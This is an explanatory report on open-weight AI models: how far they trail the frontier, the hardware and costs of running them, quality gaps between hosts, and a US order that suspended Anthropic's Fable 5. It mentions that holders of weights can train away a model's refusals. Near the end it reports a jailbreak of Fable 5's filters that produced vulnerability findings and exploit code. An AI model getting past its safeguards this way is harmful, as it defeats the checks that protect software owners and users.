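# Open-weight release of near-frontier AI models and what it changes for the people who use them

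## What open-weight release means and how far open models trail the frontier

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download and run on computers they control. People use the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, through a website or a programming interface (API), while the company keeps the model itself. The timeline of open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Most of its entries since the start of 2025 come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A near-frontier model matches the best publicly available models or trails them by months, either overall or in a single risky field such as hacking. Several open-weight models now fit that description, and a developer cannot recall such a model after publishing it.

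### Weights and what people do with them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them. During training, software processes enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. Later rounds of training adjust them further so that the model tends to give useful answers, write working code and refuse some requests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

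To run a model, software converts the user's text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A user who has downloaded the weights can do this on any machine that is powerful enough, without involving the developer. With hosted access, the model runs on someone else's computers, and the user only sends and receives text.

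Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. As in the original training, but on a far smaller scale, the software adjusts the weights slightly for each example so that the desired answer becomes more likely. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, or a ministry might do so on text in a language that the developer neglected. The result is a modified copy, called a derivative, which its maker can often publish. Anyone who runs, adapts, hosts or builds on another organisation's model is a downstream user.

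Weights usually come with a licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change, pass on and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, sorts downloadable models into three classes by their licence terms. It labels OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b "unrestricted", Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 "restricted use", and Meta's older OPT-175B "non-commercial". These terms have only legal force, because the file runs just as well for someone who ignores them.

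Open source, as programmers use the term, requires more than downloadable weights. Lambert reserves it for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the whole process. His examples include EleutherAI's Pythia and OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source is the standard one, asks for. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what the developer trained it on. Not knowing the training data matters for every comparison of test scores below.

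### From internal use to download

Irene Solaiman argued in a 2023 paper that release is a gradient with many positions between open and closed. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) recommends her paper as a starting point. At the closed end, a developer uses a model only in-house. For example, Epoch AI's database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 as unreleased.

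Vetted access, the next form of release, limits a model to selected or registered users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

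Most people know AI models through public hosted access. Some services offer only a website, as Inflection did with Inflection-1 in 2023. Most add an API, which lets businesses build the model into their own products. The host receives every request, so it can filter requests, charge for them or close an account. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the host trains and serves an adapted copy. The customer gets a model that behaves differently from the standard one but never receives the model file.

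Once users download a model's weights, they decide what hardware it runs on, what data it processes and how to modify it. The developer learns none of this unless someone reports it.

A single model can be available in several of these ways at once. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July, and a person who types into Moonshot's website today has hosted access to an open-weight model. So "open" describes what people can do with a model, not how any particular person uses it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, instead ran the weights itself for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff downloaded them from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on rented servers without using Z.ai's service.

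### A decision that runs one way

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Beijing organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing risk in open models. Every copy of the weights is identical to the original and works on its own, so if the developer deletes the download page, copies on other sites and private disks run exactly as before.

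A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, ban a user, strengthen a safeguard when somebody finds a way around it, or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Server-side safeguards, such as filters, monitors and account controls, run on the host's machines and are not included in the released file. Built-in safeguards, such as trained refusals, are included, but people who hold the weights can often train them away.

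A developer who is unsure about a model's dangers has a reason to wait, because it can still decide later whether to release the model. But private hosting, adaptation and some kinds of safety research are impossible in the meantime, and Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. (Z.ai publishes its models, so it has a stake in that view.) The risk that one release adds, called its marginal risk, also depends on what people can already download. If another company is going to publish something comparable in a few months, holding back delays access by only those months. AISI describes that interval as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

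### Measuring the lag

The lag of an open-weight model is the difference between two dates. If the model scores s on some test, then

lag = (date its weights became public) − (earliest date on which a closed model scored s or higher).

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, is a good example because two governments tested it. AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks suited to a technically minded novice to eight tasks that require ten or more years of experience. Each model tested had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Both closed models date from 5 February 2026, a little over four months (131 days) before GLM-5.2.

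In AISI's longer tests, GLM-5.2 matched a different model, Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025, 204 days (just under seven months) before GLM-5.2. These tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must break into step by step. AISI published full results for one range, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across about twenty machines and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5. This result sets the upper end of AISI's estimate that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it measured from January to September 2025.

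AISI puts less weight on the longer figure because it has few ranges and many short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but the models' prices differ widely. At list prices, a full range run cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could afford many more attempts with the cheap models, so the practical gap for them may be smaller than the measured lag in months, at least on tasks where more attempts help.

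CAISI placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 on hacking, in line with AISI's results on short tasks. On overall ability, CAISI placed it near GPT-5.2, which was released on 11 December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months (187 days) behind.

CAISI combined many tests into one number using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves a given task half of the time would solve it 91% of the time with 400 more points.

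The single number hides a good deal. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
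| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

In school mathematics, the open model and the closed ones all score close to full marks, so the results don't separate them. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as GPT-5.5. Estimates of the lag based on a single row of this table could therefore range from zero to many months.

### Why the estimates differ

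Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. Since Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, that would mean a lag of at most two months. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI wrote.

The usual explanation for such a discrepancy is contamination. Questions from public benchmarks end up in training data, or developers tune their models to the benchmarks until scores overstate general ability. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, measures how much this might matter. It divides the scale of each of 17 benchmarks into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds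 on 12 September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 reached on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such comparisons, open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Contamination probably accounts for part of this large difference, but hosting may also contribute. People who run private tests often send them to outside companies that host open models and promise not to keep the data, and these hosts sometimes serve a subtly worse version of the model. Several of the "private" benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which if anything raises closed models' scores and widens the gap. The hosting problem doesn't affect CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the weights itself and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's own scores on two tests. But difficulty may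 explain as much of the gap as secrecy does, because easy tests compress the differences between models whether or not anyone has seen the questions. On ExploitBench, which is public, GLM-5.2 trails by about as much, in proportion, as it does on PortBench.

Epoch AI's figure is lower than CAISI's because Epoch used a lenient test for when an open model has caught up, not because of contamination. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the best open model available and asked how far back they had to go before the best closed model was no longer clearly better. The average was four months. They redrew their benchmark scores at random many times, recalculated each model's standing on their combined index, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher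 than the closed model's, the average rose to six months, the same as the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 in CAISI's assessment.

The intervals in Epoch AI's table show why the rule matters. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, with a range of 156 to 167. The ranges overlap even though the scores differ by about eight points. Eight points is also the average gap that Epoch AI found, and roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

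Leading companies do not always release their strongest systems, as Epoch AI points out, so the true frontier may have reached a given score earlier than the public record shows. Published lags are therefore minimum figures in this respect, and no outsider knows how far they fall short. A secret model would lengthen GLM-5.2's lag if it had reached the level GLM-5.2 later matched in, say, the autumn of 2025. Mythos Preview does not lengthen the lag, despite scoring far above GLM-5.2 in the table, because Opus 4.6 had already reached that level two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

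Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the frontier depend heavily on how it is measured. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied with OpenAI's then-current GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. That suggests hardly any lag. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that it trailed by at least four months and probably six. The UK and US governments' joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found a wide gap in hacking. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. When asked to attack 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome,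 while the strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41. Arena voters mostly judge short conversations, and a model can do well in those but fall far short on a twenty-hour job.

### The newest figures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, measures lag, as defined above, on a single combined index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Raschka dates each open model from the day its weights became public and compares it only with closed models that the public could use. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current open-weight leader, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. For earlier models, Raschka gives lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1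 and 95 for Kimi K3.

By 3 December the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, though neither the model nor its score had changed. The lag at release is fixed, but the age of the best open score grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI's average uses the second measure. Two accurate reports can therefore give two months and three months for the same model, depending on which measure they use.

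Kimi K3.1 Pro is further behind in hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that it performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences, a lag of four to five months by the time its weights were published. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The lags are mostly longer on specialised or unfamiliar tasks than on broad indexes.

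The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. AISI saw it narrow in hacking between 2025 and July 2026, and in December judged that it had "broadly held". *How far behind are open models* reports that it has grown since DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but the earlier number covers almost three years and the later one only five months. So few leading open models come out each year that one strong release can move any of these figures by weeks or months. Estimates also differ for a single model. AISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

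Comparisons over several years are also difficult because tests become less useful over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* (2026) therefore splits the history into eras and sets the best result of each era to 100. On that scale, Llama 2 scored 39.9 when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored within 1.5 points of GPT-4o. Open models have come much closer to the frontier since 2023, but most of that progress happened before 2025, and the figures since then show no steady trend.

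Judging the gap in ability from a lag in months also requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. Mozilla's estimate uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete in half of their attempts. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as those open models could, and the length that closed models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4 months. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean that closed models handled tasks nearly 2.8 times as long. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3 when he writes that "the months are denser now".

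All of these measurements also show only how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. They don't predict when an open model will match today's best closed one, and AISI warned in July that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

For many downstream users, how far a model trails the frontier matters less than whether it is good enough for their work. Mozilla considers both open and closed models adequate for tasks of under eight hours. This view draws on data from METR, which counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half of the time. For users who need reliable results, the useful limit of either kind of model is likely to be much shorter.

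## What it takes to run and adapt a downloaded model

The leading open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer. A user who wants to run one must get hardware with enough memory, choose how precisely to store the weights, set up software that answers requests, and check that the model works as its developer intended. Many users instead rent the model from a company that has already done this.

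### Finding enough memory

A computer has to read billions of weights for every token it produces, and ordinary memory is too slow for this to work well. Operators therefore load the weights into accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once and have their own fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a common choice, has 141 GB. A short formula gives the space that the weights need ("parameter" is another word for weight):

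memory for weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's numerical precision is how many bits each of its numbers takes up. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16.

GLM-5.2's published file contains 753,329,940,480 parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, and Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model. In 16 bits, GLM-5.3 therefore needs 753.3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,507 billion bytes, or about 1.5 TB. In 8 bits it needs 753 GB, and in 4 bits 377 GB. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters, which cannot be right, because an 8-bit file of that many would be less than half the size of the real one.)

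The actual 8-bit file is about 756 GB, according to JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*. Most of the extra 2 to 3 GB comes from two tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Each has 154,880 × 6,144 entries, and storing them in 16 bits instead of 8 adds 1.9 GB together.

Dividing 756 GB by 141 GB gives 5.4, so six H200s could hold the 8-bit weights. In practice operators use eight, because servers usually come with eight and the software splits the model evenly between them. vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of a popular serving program, lists one such server as enough for the 8-bit version. The same division for each precision, and for Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, gives these minimums:

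| Model and precision | Weights by the formula | H200s needed to hold them | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 16 bits | 1,507 GB | 11 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3, 8 bits | 753 GB | 6 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3, 4 bits | 377 GB | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 16 bits | 5,600 GB | 40 | 5 |
| Kimi K3, 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 20 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 10 | 2 |

Only the last row matters for Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained the model to work in 4 bits and publishes it that way. Compressing it to 4 bits again won't make it fit in 640 GB, as a commenter on Hugging Face explained to a user who hoped it would. The download is 1.56 TB. Its format stores a scaling number for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to 1.49 TB, and some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Running it therefore takes at least twelve H200s, which in practice means two full servers.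 According to vLLM's guide *Kimi K3*, eight newer chips with more memory are enough, though the guide recommends several servers for production traffic.

Both models are mixtures of experts. Most of their weights belong to separate blocks, called experts, and each model uses only a few of these for each token. GLM-5.3 uses 8 of 256, so each token involves only about 39 billion of its parameters. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

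The formula also leaves out the memory that the model uses while it runs. The software stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. GPUStack's *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, the description of a 4-bit copy, gives measurements from eight accelerators with 141 GB each. The 8-bit weights took about 94 GB per card and left room for 608,000 tokens, while the 4-bit weights took 56 GB and left room for 1,257,000. The 38 GB saved on each card made room for 649,000 more tokens, at about 59 kB per token on each card.

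GLM-5.3 can handle conversations of about a million tokens. At 59 kB per token, one conversation of that length needs 61 GB per card on top of the 94 GB of 8-bit weights. This is too much for an H200 but fits on Nvidia's newer B200, which has 180 GB, so vLLM recommends eight B200s for the full length. Busy services need even more hardware, and Nvidia publishes layouts for GLM-5.3 that use 16 or 24 H200s.

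### Choosing the precision

Quantisation stores a model in fewer bits by rounding its weights. GPUStack quantised only GLM-5.3's experts, which hold 734 of the model's 753 billion parameters, and left the rest as Z.ai had published it. It divided the experts' weights into groups of 128. For each group it stored one scale s and replaced every weight w with a whole number q, one of 16 possible values, so that s × q was as close as possible to w. It tried eleven scales per group and kept the one with the smallest squared error. With the scales included, the file came to about 400 GB, compared with the formula's 377 GB.

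GPUStack then compared the copy with Z.ai's 8-bit original. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, the original answered 89.7% correctly and the copy 90.3%, a difference of about five answers in 792 attempts. The two also predicted unseen text almost equally well. This is good evidence that the compression did little harm to performance on short tasks. The evidence for long tasks is weaker because GPUStack ran a long software-engineering test on the original but reported no result for the copy.

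The choice of precision also limits which hardware can run the model. GPUStack's copy runs only on Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20 chips. On others, including newer ones, it fails without a clear error message. Owners of newer chips need a different 4-bit copy, such as Inferact's, which is about 465 GB. Hugging Face lists 120 quantised copies of GLM-5.3, not all with test results. SGLang is another serving program, and its guide, *GLM-5.3*, recommends the 8-bit version and calls one 4-bit copy experimental because its accuracy figures are not yet available.

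### Serving the model and paying for it

Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang can serve a downloaded model. The operator enters a command that names the model and the number of accelerators, and the program splits the weights across them. It then accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so an application written for OpenAI's models needs little more than a new address. SGLang also accepts Anthropic's format, and its guide has instructions for connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a private copy of GLM-5.3.

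New models can be much harder to set up. In a discussion on the page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, one user described trying to run the model soon after its release on two servers with eight H200s each. A special version of vLLM put 130 GB of weights on each card instead of the expected 98, and doubling the number of cards barely helped. SGLang worked after two fixes to the network and file settings. It took 13 minutes to start and produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single request, so a 512-token answer took about half a minute. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to 147 tokens per second. Moonshot's 4-bit format slows the H200 down because the chip can't calculate with it directly and must convert the weights first.

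A downloaded model may run and answer prompts but still have faults. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a set of tests that anyone serving Moonshot's models can use to find particular kinds of error. A mathematics test with answers of up to 98,304 tokens exposes cache errors and damage from quantisation that short tests miss. Other tests check image input and tool calls, the structured commands through which a model searches the web or runs code. The full set took about 15 hours on two eight-accelerator servers, hardware that few small organisations have to spare.

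*GLM-5.3 GPU Requirements*, published by Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, lists rental prices of $11.44 an hour for the cheapest configuration that can hold GLM-5.3, with 411 GB of memory, and $81.68 an hour for eight Nvidia B300s, which can hold the 16-bit version. A year of continuous use would cost about $100,000 and $716,000, respectively. These prices don't include the staff who keep the service running.

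Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* lists an API price of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Counting only output, the cheapest rented machine, at $11.44 an hour, would have to produce about 720 tokens per second around the clock to match that price. GPUStack measured 66 tokens per second for a single request on its eight-card server and nearly 1,800 for 256 requests at once. GPUStack's hardware differs from Spheron's, but in general a server is cheaper than the API only when many people keep it busy.

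Large hosts can also use more efficient hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for GLM-5.3* measured the model on coding-agent work at 125 tokens per second for each user. The hardware cost $0.012 per million tokens on Nvidia's GB300 systems, which link 72 accelerators, and $0.033 on the B200. These figures aren't comparable with the output price above because they include input tokens, which are much cheaper to process, but they show that the model costs almost three times as much to run on a widely used chip as on the best equipment. Self-hosting therefore rarely saves money for someone with light or irregular use, and the main reason to do it is usually control.

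### What control of the weights allows

A hospital or a ministry can run a downloaded model on a network with no internet connection, so no prompt or document leaves the building. A local copy also keeps working when a hosted service changes or closes.

The second big difference is unrestricted fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API decides which models customers may adapt, which methods they may use and which training examples it will accept. Someone who has the weights faces none of these limits, but can accidentally damage the model's safety training.

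The hardware is again the main obstacle. In a common method for adjusting every weight, the software keeps 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the direction in which to change it, and 12 for a more precise copy and a record of recent changes. For GLM-5.3 this comes to 753.3 billion × 16 = 12 TB, or 86 H200s, before counting any memory for the training text. Most users therefore choose a cheaper method, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

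W′ = W + BA

Only B and A change during training. One of GLM-5.3's tables has 6,144 × 12,288 entries, about 75 million. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they have 32 × (6,144 + 12,288) = 589,824 entries, less than 1% as many. The original weights still have to fit in memory, but the software no longer needs to store 14 additional bytes for each of them.

Hosted services can supply the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, launched Tinker in October 2025 for fine-tuning open-weight models with LoRA. The customer writes the training program and chooses the examples and the way of scoring answers, and Tinker runs each step on its own accelerators. This gives the customer much more freedom than just uploading a file of examples. The customer can also download the trained matrices B and A and, because the original model is public, use them with the same model on another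 machine.

Tinker doesn't offer everything a download does. Customers have to send their training data to an outside company, they can adapt only the models on Tinker's list, and the company can refuse to serve them. These limits may not matter to a business that wants a model to write in its house style, but a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to outsiders still needs its own servers.

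Downloaded weights let researchers study a model's inner workings, which hosted fine-tuning does not. An ordinary API returns only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. With the weights, a researcher can test whether a particular part of the model causes a particular behaviour by recording the numbers that pass between layers as the model processes a question, changing some of them, and seeing how the answer changes. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on an identical copy years later. On GLM-5.3 such work takes at least half a server, so researchers with small budgets have to use smaller open models and hope that the findings apply to larger ones.

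### Renting an open model from another company

Publication also lets companies that had no part in making a model sell access to it. GLM-5.3 is available from 24 hosts, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Some of them offer more than one version, for instance a fast one at a higher price, which makes 28 offers in all. The differences are large:

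| GLM-5.3 across 28 offers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $0.12 | $2.52 |
| Cost of one test task | $0.45 | $34.52 |
| Time for one test task | 5.6 minutes | 26.7 minutes |
| Failed requests | 0% | 18.9% |

The cheapest host, Multiverse Computing, charges $0.64 per million output tokens. To match that price, someone renting the $11.44-an-hour machine would have to generate about 5,000 tokens per second, more than GPUStack reached in any output test on its eight cards. For people who care mainly about price, competition between hosts helps more than the ability to download the model. But faster hosts often charge more, and one of the three fastest offers failed on 18.9% of requests.

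Hosts did not always compete on price. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Chinese traffic from the last quarter of 2025. Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's price for popular models, but they differed much more in speed, in the longest text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Some returned an empty answer marked as a success. By choosing a suitable host for each request, the researchers cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. They did not check whether the answers were equally good, and several of them work for a company that sells this kind of selection.

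The quality of a model's answers can differ considerably between hosts. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran official weights on its own servers as a reference and gave the same tests to commercial hosts. For GLM-5.2, the worst hosts scored at most half as high as the reference on a set of difficult science questions. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a test of tool calls, while the reference scored 37%. Most hosts of DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the reference, so poor quality is avoidable.

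Epoch AI had earlier found similar gaps while preparing *Why benchmarking is hard*. It tested the older GLM-4.6 through 15 hosts, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond ranged from around 80% to below 40%, The Decoder reports. Moonshot also tested various hosts after users complained about low scores, and it called the differences "widespread".

A host can produce poor results even with the correct weights. The worst GLM-5.2 hosts limited the length of answers and cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Some gpt-oss-120b hosts misread the model's tool calls, or got much less reasoning from it at the same setting. Moonshot traced many complaints it received to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token.

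Quantisation is another possible cause, and customers often cannot see it. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may use lower precision without telling customers. The effect on quality is less clear. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 offers of gpt-oss-120b and found that 8-bit versions scored 9 points lower than 16-bit ones on a competition mathematics test. But it gives the largest gap on that test as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. OpenAI also publishes most of this model in 4 bits, so a 16-bit version is not the original. GPUStack's careful comparison found no measurable loss from much stronger compression, though it used a different model and easier tests. Hidden quantisation may well lower quality in some cases, but so far there is stronger evidence for limits on answer length and faulty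 tool calls as causes.

Anyone with enough hardware can check a host of an open-weight model by comparing its output with their own copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) tested one method by sending 2,000 prompts to five hosts of a small Llama model, running the answers through a reference copy, and measuring how far each token differed from what that copy would have chosen. A high score shows that the host does something differently, but not that its answers are worse, since a harmless difference in prompt formatting can also raise the score. Customers of a closed model have no reference copy and must trust the company that runs it.

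A model's licence can limit who may host it. Moonshot's licence restricts commercial use of Kimi K3, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 11 hosts, fewer than half as many as for GLM-5.3. The licence and the model's size may both be reasons. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* lists the licence as "other", so a company that wants to sell access should read the terms rather than assume they match GLM-5.2's.

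### Who downloads and who rents

The same record shows 442,064 downloads of GLM-5.3, but this is a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face generally counts requests for a small settings file, and one organisation can make many such requests each time its servers restart. If every download were a separate working copy on eight H200s, GLM-5.3 would occupy 3.5 million H200s. The count also misses people who got the model from another site or from a colleague. By comparison, GPUStack's 4-bit copy had 913 downloads in a month.

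The share of users who host their own models is unknown, because hosts' records cover only the models people rent and private copies leave no public record. In Li and colleagues' data, five groups of models accounted for 87.4% of the requests shown, and older versions stayed in use after newer ones came out, perhaps because businesses had already tested them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automated work and describes personal agents on users' own machines as a large, mostly ignored market, but it gives no figures for either.

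Given these costs, the release of a model like GLM-5.3 directly benefits hosting companies, which get a product they did not have to develop. It also directly benefits large organisations with steady demand or confidential data, and researchers and government testers with access to a server. Small firms and private individuals benefit mainly through the hosts, from lower prices and a choice of suppliers, and have to trust their chosen host to run the model properly. Many more people can benefit directly from smaller models. At 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b needs about 120 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 GB for its weights, which fits on a single accelerator.

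## Who can withdraw or change a model that users depend on

Someone who uses a model through a host keeps access only as long as the host offers it. If the model is closed, its developer can also change how it behaves at any time. A government can give orders to both the host and the developer. In June 2026 the US government issued an order concerning Anthropic's newest models, and every customer lost access to them the same day.

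### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters on hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

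The order cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, without naming any such use. The apparent trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit.

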